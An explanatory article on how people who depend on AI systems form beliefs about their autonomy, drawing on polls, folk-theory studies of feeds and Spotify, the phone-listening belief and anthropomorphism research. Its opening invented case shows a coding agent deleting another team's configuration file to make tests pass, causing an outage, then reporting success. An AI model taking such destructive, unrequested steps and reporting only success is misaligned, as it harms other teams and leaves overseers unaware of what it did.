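# How communities form beliefs about the autonomy of the AI systems they depend on

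## What it means to believe an AI system acts on its own

People who regularly use an AI system form beliefs about how much it does by itself. Some think a chatbot recites text that programmers wrote, while others think an automated assistant has begun to pursue plans that nobody gave it. Most have no way to check. A system's operator, the company or public body that runs it, can read its records and change how it behaves. Everyone else sees the results and fills in the rest from experience, guesswork and hearsay.

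These beliefs matter most in practice in a dependent community, which is a group of people who rely on the same system, cannot easily replace it, and talk to one another about it. Examples include programmers at a firm with only one approved coding assistant and couriers who get all their jobs through one dispatch app. If one courier decides that the app punishes people who decline jobs, the others will probably hear about it, and some will stop declining jobs whether or not it is true.

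Autonomy here means the degree to which a system chooses its steps, starts actions and carries them out without a person directing or approving them. A system can be autonomous in this sense whether or not it is conscious. It can also have some parts of autonomy without the others. A nightly backup script runs with nobody present but does not choose its steps. A closely supervised coding assistant may choose dozens of steps but carry out none of them until someone approves.

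### Four questions in one sentence

"The AI did it by itself" conflates at least four questions: who set the goal, who started the action, who approved it, and who knew about it. People often answer one and assume the others are settled.

In an invented but ordinary case, a programmer asks a coding agent (a language model with tools for editing files and running commands) to make a set of failing tests pass, then goes to lunch. The agent traces the failures to an old configuration file, deletes the file, reruns the tests and reports success. Another team needed that file, and that team's service goes down in the afternoon.

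The programmer set the goal of passing tests. She did not ask for a deletion; the agent chose that step itself. She started the session, but nobody directly triggered the deletion. Whether she approved it is less clear, because three weeks earlier she had turned on a setting that lets the agent run commands without asking. Nobody knew about the deletion when it happened, although the command went into a log that she could have read.

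She tells her colleagues that the agent deleted the file on its own. The colleague who installed the tool replies that it did what she told it to, with a permission she gave it. They agree on the file, the time, the command and the setting. She is thinking about who started the deletion and who knew of it, while he is thinking about the goal and the permission. More log entries will not settle their disagreement, which is about whether a standing permission counts as approval of each action taken under it. By the definition above, the agent had a good deal of autonomy over the deletion and none over the goal.

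Small changes to the facts change the answers. If the agent had asked first and the programmer had clicked "yes" without reading, she would have approved the deletion without knowing about it in any useful sense. If an engineer at the operator had added an instruction that morning to clear out unused files, the programmer would be right that she neither requested nor approved the deletion, but wrong that the agent acted by itself, because someone she could not see had directed it. Communities that depend on AI systems face this last possibility all the time, and an operator's hidden instruction can look to them exactly like a system's own choice.

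Knowledge is the weakest of the four guides to autonomy, and plausibly the most persuasive. Whether an action surprises people depends only on what they knew, so a scheduled job that everyone has forgotten will surprise them as much as an action the system started on its own. Knowledge is persuasive because an action that surprises everyone feels as if nobody was behind it.

### Three ways to be wrong

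Calling a belief about autonomy mistaken requires a rough idea of what the systems do. In late 2026, deployed agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They choose which files to use, which commands to run and what order to work in, often without a person checking each step. People still assign most of the tasks and use permissions and settings to decide which actions need approval. A plain chatbot does much less, only replying when someone writes to it.

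Over-attribution is believing that a system has more autonomy than it has, and under-attribution is believing that it has less. Someone who sees that an agent was running at three in the morning and concludes that it started on its own has over-attributed if a person scheduled the run. In the case of the deleted file, a manager who insists that an employee must have typed the command is under-attributing, and may spend a day looking for a culprit while the permission that allowed the deletion stays switched on. Over-attribution can also mislead, because blaming the agent alone takes attention away from whoever granted the permission.

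People can also be right about what happened and wrong about the cause. Suppose people say that an agent deleted a file to hide the evidence of its own bad work, when it actually deleted the file because the name matched a pattern for temporary files. This story is hard to correct, because anyone who checks it starts with the event, finds the deletion in the log and becomes more convinced. In a small real example, 14.9% of respondents to a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey agreed that AI makes things up only "when someone uses it in a bad way" (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*). Those respondents accept that chatbots fabricate answers but blame the user, although chatbots also fabricate answers to honest, well-put questions.

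One person can make more than one of these errors about a single event. The manager might believe that the agent invented its own goal, which is over-attribution on one question, and that a human approved every command, which is under-attribution on another. Sorting beliefs by the question they answer is therefore safer than sorting people into the credulous and the dismissive.

### Folk theories, rumors and trust

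Beliefs about an AI system's autonomy are usually part of a folk theory, an informal explanation of how a system works that people build from experience and hearsay and use to decide how to act. *Concepts and Folk Theories* (2011), by the psychologists Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare, treats such theories as causal explanations that people use to interpret the world and intervene in it. *Accounting for Impact?*, a study of Dutch biomedical researchers, quotes Arie Rip, who says that folk theories rest on some experience but need not have been checked systematically, and that they are robust because a group accepts them. One example, which could be correct, is "The agent deletes anything with 'old' in its name, so rename your files."

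*Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) defines rumors as unverified but useful information that people pass on in ambiguous or threatening situations to make sense of what is happening and manage the risk. A rumor can therefore be true. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, some people said that the Allies had sprayed the city with a fine gasoline mist, and others said that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles. The second claim was true, but both were rumors because the people who passed them on had no secure evidence for either. Calling a claim about an AI system a rumor likewise describes the evidence behind it and leaves open whether it is true.

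Trusting a system is different from believing it acts on its own. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust calibration is how well that attitude matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Reliance is behavior, meaning what people do with a system's output or actions. The review gives examples of both overtrust and distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

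In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if time and circumstances allow. A belief about autonomy is therefore at least two steps away from anything a person does, and it doesn't determine which way they will act. Somebody who thinks an agent works entirely unsupervised may admire it for that or refuse to give it access to any files. Over-attributing autonomy to a system is therefore different from overtrusting it. Lee and See also point out that people can trust a system as a whole or only particular functions. Beliefs about autonomy can be more or less specific in the same way. "It acts on its own" is a poor summary of an agent that edits files freely but can't send an email until a person clicks to approve it.

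Operators can respond to a worried community with a reassurance campaign or with checkable disclosure. A reassurance campaign tries to lower worry without giving the audience any new way to check the facts, such as a post promising that the agent never acts without permission. Checkable disclosure is information that outsiders can test and that could show that the operator is wrong. In the case of the deleted file, it might be a full record of commands and permissions that the two teams could compare with their own backups.

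### What people believe about present systems

No national survey samples a community that depends on an AI system, so polls show only how common such beliefs are in the general population. Poll results also depend on how the questions are worded, more than their headlines suggest.

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. They weighted the sample to match the population and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analyzed the public dataset and found that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% chose a person writing each answer in the background. Only 28% chose the correct option, that the system guesses which words should come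 next from patterns it has learned.

All three wrong answers describe a system that composes nothing, so the 72% of respondents who chose them mildly under-attributed autonomy, since choosing words is a modest form of choosing steps. But many chatbots can now search the web, so a person who answers "looking up" is partly right, though not about how the sentences are produced. None of the four options described a system with more autonomy than it has, so the question could detect under-attribution but not over-attribution, and the 72% figure can't show which error is more common.

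Using AI regularly seems to teach people very little about how it produces its replies. Among regular users, Mishra found that 27% answered correctly and 44% chose the database, practically the same as everyone else.

The Wisconsin survey comes closer to measuring belief in autonomy itself. Eom and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,519 US adults online from October 7 to 16, 2025, and asked how far they agreed with statements about generative AI, which produces text, images or music. The table combines all degrees of agreement, and separately all degrees of disagreement.

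| "GenAI systems…" | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "can only do what humans tell them to do" | 41.5% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
| "can make the right decisions without human supervision" | 22.3% | 25.0% | 52.8% |
| "can distinguish what is right and wrong" | 20.2% | 24.1% | 55.6% |
| "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions" | 65.3% | 23.5% | 11.3% |

Eom and colleagues conclude that Americans see generative AI as having limited agency. The answers lean that way, but the statements mix up the four questions. A respondent who thinks about goals can reasonably agree that systems do only what humans tell them to do, while one who thinks about steps should disagree, at least about agents. The 41.5% must include both kinds of respondent. The statement about decisions without supervision has a different flaw, because it combines quality with independence. Someone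 who believes that AI systems constantly make unsupervised decisions, and make them badly, would disagree with it, and so would someone who believes that a human checks everything.

Nearly two thirds wanted the systems held responsible for their decisions. As few as about 7% of respondents could be in both this group and the 41.5%. The two positions seem at odds, but some people may have had the makers in mind.

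What respondents read beforehand may also have influenced their answers. The introduction said that some AI technologies "can do what they need to do without human supervision", with self-driving cars as an example. A second description, only for generative AI, called it "a tool". The first nudges respondents toward seeing AI as autonomous and the second away from it, but the size of each effect is unknown. This survey and Searchlight's are also more than a year old, and agents have become much more capable since.

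Two further findings affect how to interpret such answers. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), reports that people in the United States and India lack words for what chatbots do and use human ones such as "thinking" and "reading". A user who says that the chatbot "decided" something may be reporting a belief about its autonomy, or may just have no other verb for what it did. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, whose data run to August 2026, found that people's knowledge of AI does not match their own estimate of it.

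### What people fear about future ones

Polls about danger produce much larger numbers, but they don't measure whether people believe AI acts on its own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The words "concerned", "future", "could" and "potentially" make it easy to say yes. Far fewer people agree when the wording is more definite. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters, polled from May 29 to June 3, thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran with *The Economist* at almost the same time, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed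 that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. The months between the polls, or the difference between voters and adults, may explain some of the gap between these figures, but wording probably explains most of it.

How a question is asked matters just as much when it is about autonomy. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from mid-September, most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents to choose which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it. These results are compatible because a person can worry about both but worry more about humans.

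Neither poll shows that the public overestimates the autonomy of the AI systems it uses now. Someone can believe that today's chatbot fetches its answers from a database and still fear what will replace it in ten years. Given the size of the two groups, many Americans very likely hold both views. A community that fears AI in general may still underestimate the autonomy of the agent on its own computers.

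Most of the same Quinnipiac respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, the people best placed to tell them how these systems work. Of those surveyed, 45% said they did not trust these leaders at all, and another 29% said they did not trust them much.

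## How users work out a theory of a system they cannot see into

People who don't trust an operator's account of its system, or never get one, work out their own from what the system does. When it behaves unexpectedly, they look for a cause, borrow an explanation from something familiar, test it, and then keep or change it. Many people skip steps, and many never test their explanation.

"Folk" describes this way of explaining, whoever uses it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too, sometimes alongside a technical account. But most of the detailed research is about ordinary users of social media feeds and music apps. A feed has far less autonomy than a coding agent, but its users can't see into it either.

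### From a surprise to a theory

Users can only form a theory of a system if they know it exists. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, found that 62.5% of 40 Facebook users did not know that software filtered their friends' posts. The title quotes a participant who had explained a friend's missing posts by assuming that the two of them weren't close. People who don't know that software is making choices will attribute those choices to other people, which is an extreme form of under-attribution.

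In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami and colleagues (2016) studied the theories people form once they start asking how their feed works. They interviewed 40 Facebook users, a varied but non-random sample, before, during and after showing them their own feeds in a new form. According to Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*, a tool called FeedVis set each person's feed beside everything their friends had posted, and showed whose posts appeared often and whose rarely. The interviews produced ten folk theories.

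| Theory | What its holders believed |
|---|---|
| Personal Engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see |
| Global Popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a photo or video |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who are like you |
| Original Content | Your own photo travels further than one you reshare |
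| Control Panel | What you have hidden, and your other settings, shape the feed |
| Loud and Quiet Friends | People who post constantly crowd out everyone else |
| Fresh Blood | New friends get extra space |
| Randomness | The feed shows a random share of each friend's posts |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing, powerful and beyond understanding |

These theories differ widely in how much they attribute to the software. If loud friends simply crowd out quiet ones, the software needs to do very little selecting. The Eye of Providence theory is at the other extreme. One man who held it noticed that he was seeing his friends' "very liberal posts" and concluded that Facebook had worked out his politics.

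The FeedVis display gave people visible hints of what the algorithm had done, which the researchers call "seams", without explaining the algorithm. These hints were enough for people to form theories quickly, but nobody could check whether the ten theories were correct, because Facebook did not disclose exactly how the feed worked. An operator that shows users a little more of its system should expect them to form more theories, some of which will be wrong.

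People could also hold a theory without being able to use it. When the researchers asked participants to change what appeared in their feeds, they drew on only two of the ten theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel, both of which involve something the user can do. Eight of the 40 participants could not think of any way to do it. One woman, asked how she would get a cousin's story to appear, said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

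A wrong theory can still be useful. Quartz recounts a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of how people think about home thermostats. Some people treat the thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which is roughly correct. Others treat it as a valve, like a tap that lets more heat through the further they turn it. The valve theory is wrong, but people who hold it sometimes use less energy. So when a community reports that its theory of an AI system "works", the theory may have led to good habits without being correct.

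### Where people get their material

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, asked people where their ideas about how feeds work had come from. They interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, aged 19 to 25, at and around a US university. Each participant arranged cards, one for each factor they had mentioned, to show how they thought the platform decided who saw their posts. The interviewer then gave them cards with factors from earlier research and asked them to adjust the arrangement.

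Most participants (89%) drew on the platform. They noticed patterns in their feeds, watched how the feed reacted to what they did, and drew inferences from the buttons. One person had seen an option to hide "content like this" and took it as proof that content counted in the ranking. Half combined such observations with outside sources, mainly friends, partners and the press. The few who relied only on the platform all had above-average web skills, and the few who relied only on other people all had below-average skills, but the numbers are so small that this is a hint at most.

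The way people combined sources may have made their theories seem better supported than they were. One participant had noticed in high school that strangers' posts appeared when a friend had commented on them. Years later a boyfriend, who had read a post on Reddit, said that likes and comments drove the feed, and the participant took this as confirmation. The participant felt there were two independent pieces of evidence, but the second was an anonymous claim repeated by someone trusted. If the Reddit author had reasoned from the same sort of observation, there was only one piece of evidence.

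DeVito and colleagues judged 60.7% of the theories to be malleable and 28.6% to be rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant stated a theory as fact, then called it a guess when the interviewer pressed. Another rejected every extra card, each of which named a new factor to consider. The malleable share may be too high, since people handed a stack of new factors could feel some pressure to use them, even after hearing that there are no wrong answers. In this small group, the rigid theories tended to belong to people who relied on their own observations and drew elaborate inferences from them, which suggests that experience may not correct false beliefs.

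### Borrowed analogies

People can see that something happened, but to explain what kind of thing is behind it, they usually compare it to something they already know. *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and for Twitter from 3,375 people and grouped them statistically into a smaller number of shared theories.

Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, show how much depends on the choice of analogy. They interviewed 30 people in Costa Rica and ran focus groups with another 22, who drew how Spotify picks music for them. Participants relied mainly on two analogies.

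Some people treated Spotify as a social being that watched them. They called it "my little buddy" or a stalker, and drew it with eyes, arms and legs. They mostly accepted being watched in exchange for good recommendations, but they objected when it pestered them, much as they would with a friend. They thought it recommended music by finding people similar to them and averaging those people's tastes.

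Others treated Spotify as a machine that they could train. They drew boxes, circles and the company's logo. One engineering student called the service a "feedback control system". They believed that likes, skips and deletions would narrow the recommendations until they fitted only one person. Juliana, a doctoral student, tried to teach the service by deleting songs she disliked, which she described in terms that the researchers compare to training a pet.

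Some people thought of Spotify as a buddy who watches them, and others as a machine they can train. Both analogies are partly right, because Spotify records what people play and responds to feedback, but they lead to different behavior. People who see a machine take on the task of training it, while people who see a buddy try to manage a relationship with it. Technical education did not determine which analogy people chose. Some of the engineers personified Spotify, some of the artists saw it as a system, and people could move between the two views.

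The social analogy also tends to merge the software with the company. Maria, a participant, said that "he wants us to be friends because he is making money". The company makes the money and sets that goal, while the software picks the songs. Once users call both "he", they can no longer ask which one directed the other, which is the question that matters for autonomy.

The researchers arrived at exactly two theories partly because they picked out the most coherent and typical ones. *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*, a later study of Spotify users, sorted their ideas into seven theories.

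### Trying it out, and trying again

A theory that works one month may fail the next because the operator has changed something. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) studied 25 LGBTQ+ social media users through seven weeks of written and drawn exercises, followed by interviews. Many had strong reasons to care who saw which post, so they were probably more alert than most users.

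DeVito sorts people's theorizing into four levels. A coding agent that deletes files can illustrate them, although the study itself was about social platforms:

- Basic awareness: the agent does something in the background.
- Causal powers: the agent removes files.
- Mechanistic fragments: file names, dates and test results all affect what it removes.
- Mechanistic ordering: if no test uses a file, the agent checks the name, and if the name contains "old", it deletes the file.

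All 25 participants in DeVito's study noticed changes to their platforms, and 22 noticed a change in how the software sorted or removed content. But they often misidentified what had changed. When DeVito asked specifically about changes to algorithms, slightly under half of the answers described visible features such as buttons and layouts. A new button is easier to see than a new ranking rule, so users blame the button. DeVito counted any change a user perceived, whether or not the platform had altered anything, because people adapt to what they think has happened.

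People first decided whether the change was worth working out, which depended mostly on whether it fitted what they thought the platform was for. If it didn't, many left, while those who needed the platform stayed and used it less. One participant described Facebook as "The platform everyone hates but everyone uses." If people did try to work out the change, their approach depended on their level. Those at the two lower levels waited, poked around for a while (one allowed an hour at most) and adjusted old habits. Those at the two upper levels asked friends, read help pages and ran tests.

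A few users fought back instead. One thought that Facebook had begun to favor a user's closest contacts, so they looked up neglected friends and liked their old posts. Another recruited nine friends to test whether different reactions had different effects. Three of the ten clicked only "like" on an agreed set of pages, groups and people, three clicked only "love", three reacted as usual and one did not react at all. They charted what appeared in their feeds and concluded that "love" brought more of the same content.

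This test had comparison groups, a plan and written records, which made it more rigorous than nearly everything else users in these studies did to check an idea. Most folk theories are never tested even this well. The result is still weak evidence, because ten people's feeds differ for many reasons and the only person who never reacted can't show how much feeds vary on their own.

### When the system talks

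Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups with laypeople for *Into the black box* and found that participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like, and what to expect of it. They built these theories by using chatbots, comparing them to familiar objects, and interpreting terms such as "machine learning". The theories then shaped how they dealt with the chatbot.

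Technical terms can mislead users. "Machine learning" sounds as if the chatbot learns from each conversation, but the underlying model usually stays fixed between training runs, though many chatbots now keep notes about a user. Familiar tools also mislead users. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that its participants often assumed a chatbot rephrased online sources or searched databases, as did many respondents in the poll that Mishra analyzed. They seem to have borrowed the idea from search engines.

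The new source is the chatbot itself. Users can ask it why it gave a certain answer, which they can't do with a feed, and it will produce a fluent reason. But that reason is also generated text, and it may not match what happened inside the system. In DeVito and colleagues' terms, it comes from the platform, so people are likely to treat it like their own observations, but it deserves as much caution as hearsay. For example, a coding agent's statement that it deleted a file "because it was no longer needed" needs to be checked against the log.

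People also form beliefs faster about systems they can talk to. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* argues that natural-sounding replies engage the same mental channel people use to talk to one another, so beliefs about the system form quickly and with little effort. Someone puzzled by a feed has to look for an analogy, whereas a chatbot's first reply already suggests a comparison with another person. Other analogies are possible too, and members of the online communities in *Discursively negotiating AI* pictured a chatbot as anything from a "creative partner" to a "technology of power".

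Users' background knowledge matters most when a chatbot's reply makes no sense. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a finding by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro. People with computer science training, or long experience of language models, took a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted autonomously, and found the reply uncanny and frightening. They had no concept of an ordinary malfunction that would explain it, so they attributed too much autonomy to the model.

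Chatbots are also harder to test. The same question can get a different answer an hour later even if nothing has changed, so a user who rewords a request and gets a better reply can't tell whether the wording helped. The company whose name is on the screen may not have built the model. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) reports that users had simpler mental models of chatbots that involve such third parties, trusted them more and worried less. One would expect the opposite if users knew how many companies were involved.

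### When people predict correctly

The studies so far record what people believe, but they mostly can't measure how accurate those beliefs are, because companies keep the workings of their systems private. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* by building their own algorithms.

Researchers set up 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X and assigned one to each of 1,250 participants in the United States, about 50 people per algorithm. Participants saw which posts the algorithm put at the top and which at the bottom, with no explanation. They then practiced picking which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each try whether they were right. The final test was the same task without feedback, and guessing would score 50%.

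The researchers expected people to succeed only when an algorithm met three conditions:

- *Available*: the idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind. Likes do. The share of commas in a post's punctuation doesn't.
- *Compact*: the ranking follows one idea, or several that people already lump together. A formula that mixes views, likes, toxicity and factual tone fails.
- *Aligned*: the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. If the researchers add random noise to the like counts, the person's guesses stop matching. (This has nothing to do with aligning AI systems to human values.)

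People scored 85% on average when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it failed at least one. The lowest score for an algorithm that met all three was 79.6%, and the highest for any other was 61.6%. No single condition or pair of conditions made a statistically significant difference without the rest.

How complex an algorithm was to engineer had surprisingly little effect on whether people could predict it. They could predict one that used a language model to rate writing quality and another that used machine learning to detect severe toxicity. They mostly failed to predict one that counted first-person pronouns, a trivial task for a computer, because it did not occur to them that anyone would rank posts that way. Contrary to the common view that a large AI model is too complicated for people to understand, they can predict it well where it does something they would have thought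 of and would do the same way.

The result partly follows from the definitions, since a person who has the right idea and applies it as the algorithm does will almost automatically predict correctly. The experiment also measures how large the drop is when a condition fails, and gives evidence about where people go wrong. They had more trouble finding a correct theory than applying it. Those whose description fully matched the algorithm scored 97.5%, but only 61% of people found a theory that matched well or completely when all three conditions held, and fewer than 1% did when any condition failed.

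Participants instead built their theories mostly from factors they could see. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other engagement, 44% still thought that engagement mattered. More than 50 participants described adding factors after the practice round proved them wrong. One began with the posting time, then added replies, retweets and likes to explain the misses. People seldom said how these factors combined, so almost any ranking could fit their theories. The practice round often made bad theories vaguer, and so harder to refute, rather than weeding them out.

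Wrong theories sometimes predicted well too. One woman ranked shorter posts higher and got 87% right, though her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Length happened to correlate with that ratio in the posts she saw. She had good reason to feel sure of her theory, but it would probably have failed on a different set.

The experiment lasted about 20 minutes, and its algorithms stayed the same throughout and, unlike most real feeds, did not adapt to the individual. Popowski and colleagues also tested only predictions of ordinary behavior, and note that predicting errors may require knowledge of the internals. People who use an agent that can delete files most need to predict its errors. People can also predict what a system will do without knowing how autonomous it is. Someone could predict the toxicity ranking almost perfectly while believing that employees sorted the posts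 by hand.

### The phone that listens

Siles and colleagues interviewed a 23-year-old electrical engineer who used Spotify and had heard that electronic gadgets listen to people so that companies can learn their tastes. "That's a bit scary, but that's how things are," he said. Many phone users similarly believe that their phones secretly record conversations to choose advertisements.

Someone mentions a tent at dinner and sees an advertisement for one on their phone that night. The phone has a microphone, so it is easy to conclude that it was listening. The main alternative explanation is harder to think of and more complicated. It involves searches, purchases, location, the interests of friends and data that shops pass to advertising companies, all combined in ways that outsiders cannot see. If people prefer theories that are simple and easy to think of, as the participants in the ranking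 experiment did, the listening theory would appeal to them whether or not it was true.

Coincidence supplies more evidence for it than most people expect. Suppose that an advertisement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching something a person talked about that day, purely by accident, and that the person sees 50 advertisements a day. The chance is invented, but the arithmetic is general:

- Advertisements in a year: 50 × 365 = 18,250
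- Expected accidental matches: 18,250 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1.8
- Chance of at least one: 1 − 0.9999^18,250 ≈ 84%

If each person sees 50 advertisements a day, and each advertisement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a recent conversation by coincidence, about five people in six would see an eerie match within a year, with no microphone involved. A group of 200 people who talk to one another would see about one match a day. Even if the chance were ten times smaller, only 17% of people would see a match in a given year, but the group would still hear about three a month. People don't report the roughly 18,000 other advertisements each of them sees in a year.

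A single match between a conversation and an advertisement is poor evidence that phones listen. Even if a listening phone were certain to produce at least one match a year, a phone that doesn't listen would have an 84% chance of producing one, so seeing one should multiply a person's odds that phones listen by no more than 1 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.2. Coincidences rare enough to leave a 16% chance of no match all year could not explain a match every week. But weekly matches still wouldn't point to the microphone in particular, because advertisers who know what someone has searched for will often show advertisements that match what that person talks about. The advertisement may also have come before the conversation. A person may scroll past an advertisement for tents without noticing it, bring up camping at dinner, and notice the advertisement only when it appears again.

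*Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examined more than 17,000 Android apps for signs that they sent out sound, images or video without the user's knowledge. It found no app that secretly recorded audio and sent it off, but it did find apps that captured what was on the screen and passed it to outside companies. People who worried about covert recording were therefore partly right, though not about the microphone, as far as this audit could tell.

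An audit like this makes it unlikely that large numbers of ordinary Android apps were streaming conversations at the time. It doesn't rule out streaming by iPhone apps, or by Android apps and versions outside the sample. Because an automated program operated the apps, the audit could have missed anything that only a real user's behavior would trigger. An app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent a few keywords would also be much harder to detect than one that sent recordings. But the audit gives no reason to think that any of these possibilities is real.

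In October 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied in a video that the app listens through the microphone. He said that this would be a gross violation of privacy, and that users would notice their battery draining and see the indicator that phones show when the microphone is on. He attributed the matches between conversations and advertisements to earlier searches and clicks, information from advertisers, the interests of friends, advertisements that people had seen and forgotten, and chance. Anyone can look for the indicator, but users have to take most of his explanation on trust. His denial also covers only Instagram, while the belief is about phones in general.

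That same week Instagram's owner, Meta, announced that from December 2025 it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads in most countries. Someone who says "my phone uses what I say to pick ads" may now be right about what they told the assistant but wrong about what they said over dinner.

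## Why people see intentions in AI systems or deny that there are any

People who think their phones listen to them usually attribute the intention to a company rather than to the phone. With chatbots and agents, some people attribute the intention to the software itself, for example by saying that an agent deleted a file because it wanted to hide a mistake. Others insist that a program can't have intentions, so a person must be responsible for the deletion.

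Seeing intentions in an AI system and denying that it has any can both lead to errors about its autonomy, which is a separate matter. An agent can choose and carry out dozens of steps whether or not it wants anything, and someone can believe that a chatbot has feelings while knowing that it acts only when a person types. Intention and autonomy usually occur together in humans, so it is easy to infer one from the other.

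### Surprise and the need to explain

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions to things that aren't human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that how much people do this depends on three things:

- What they know about humans. People apply this knowledge to other things when it comes readily to mind and seems to fit.
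- How much they want to understand and predict the thing in front of them, which the psychologists call effectance motivation.
- How much they want company. People who lack connection to others should anthropomorphize more.

A chatbot that writes "I" and apologizes immediately reminds users of what they know about humans, and users have a strong reason to predict what an agent will do if it has permission to delete files. The theory also helps explain denial, because it predicts little anthropomorphism where these conditions are missing. An agent that reconciles invoices overnight doesn't speak to its users, puzzle them or keep them company. Few of them will see intentions in it, although it may choose far more of its own steps than the chatbot does.

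Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish the human features that designers build into a machine from the human qualities that people read into it. They imagine a robot with eyes that moves away when someone approaches. One person may conclude that the robot is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. Both have anthropomorphized it, but they will expect different things of it next. Two programmers could similarly disagree about an agent that stops halfway through a task, with one calling it careful and the other lazy.

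Much of the evidence that people anthropomorphize machines in order to predict them comes from studies of unpredictable machines. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes experiments, published by Adam Waytz, Carey Morewedge and colleagues in 2010, in which people read about gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably. People attributed significantly more human qualities to the unpredictable gadgets. They also anthropomorphized a machine more when they had an incentive to predict its behavior. Thinking of a machine in human terms made it seem more predictable, so the habit can sustain itself. Someone who decides that an agent "hates" old files will find its next deletion less puzzling, and may take this as evidence that they were right.

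According to *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, a machine that behaves unpredictably may seem to act autonomously, and because autonomy is typical of humans, people may then find it easier to attribute other human traits to the machine.

Surprise is a poor measure of autonomy. A forgotten scheduled job can startle everyone although it makes no decisions, while an agent that arranges a hundred deliveries in the expected way surprises nobody, even if it chose every step. If the results for gadgets also hold for AI agents, people will credit faulty systems with too much autonomy and reliable ones with too little. Underestimating the autonomy of reliable systems may well do more harm, because people give those systems more permissions.

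The evidence that lonely people anthropomorphize more is weaker. A 2008 study found this link, and *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reproduced it among 178 people and found that reminding them of a close relationship weakened the tendency. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) then tested 885 Americans under a plan that reviewers had approved in advance, and found little or no link (*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*). Chambers (2024), the editor who assessed that study, called the result a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*. One reviewer worried that participants' low overall anthropomorphism scores could have hidden a link, but the larger and better-planned study deserves more weight.

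Xiao and colleagues found that people anthropomorphized gadgets more when they thought the gadgets were harder to control, which fits the explanation based on prediction. None of this work settles whether lonely people see more intention in a chatbot, because the gadgets studied could not hold a conversation.

### What dependence adds

People who depend on an AI system should want more strongly to predict what it will do. A courier who gets every job through one app has more reason to work out the app's next move than a customer who orders twice a year. The courier is also busy. According to the review *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, people are especially likely to explain behavior by mental states when they are too preoccupied to work out a more elaborate cause. The review adds that a lack of personal control makes people perceive more minds around them.

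That last claim belongs to a popular line of research whose results have held up badly. *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported six experiments in which people who lacked control saw more patterns that weren't there, including conspiracies, superstitious connections and false trends in stock market information. In one experiment, people looked at grainy pictures, half of which contained a faint object such as a chair or a boat. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Loss of control leads people to seek order through superstition ritual* (2008), everyone found about 95% of the real objects, but those made to feel less in control also saw images in 43% of the pictures that contained only random dots.

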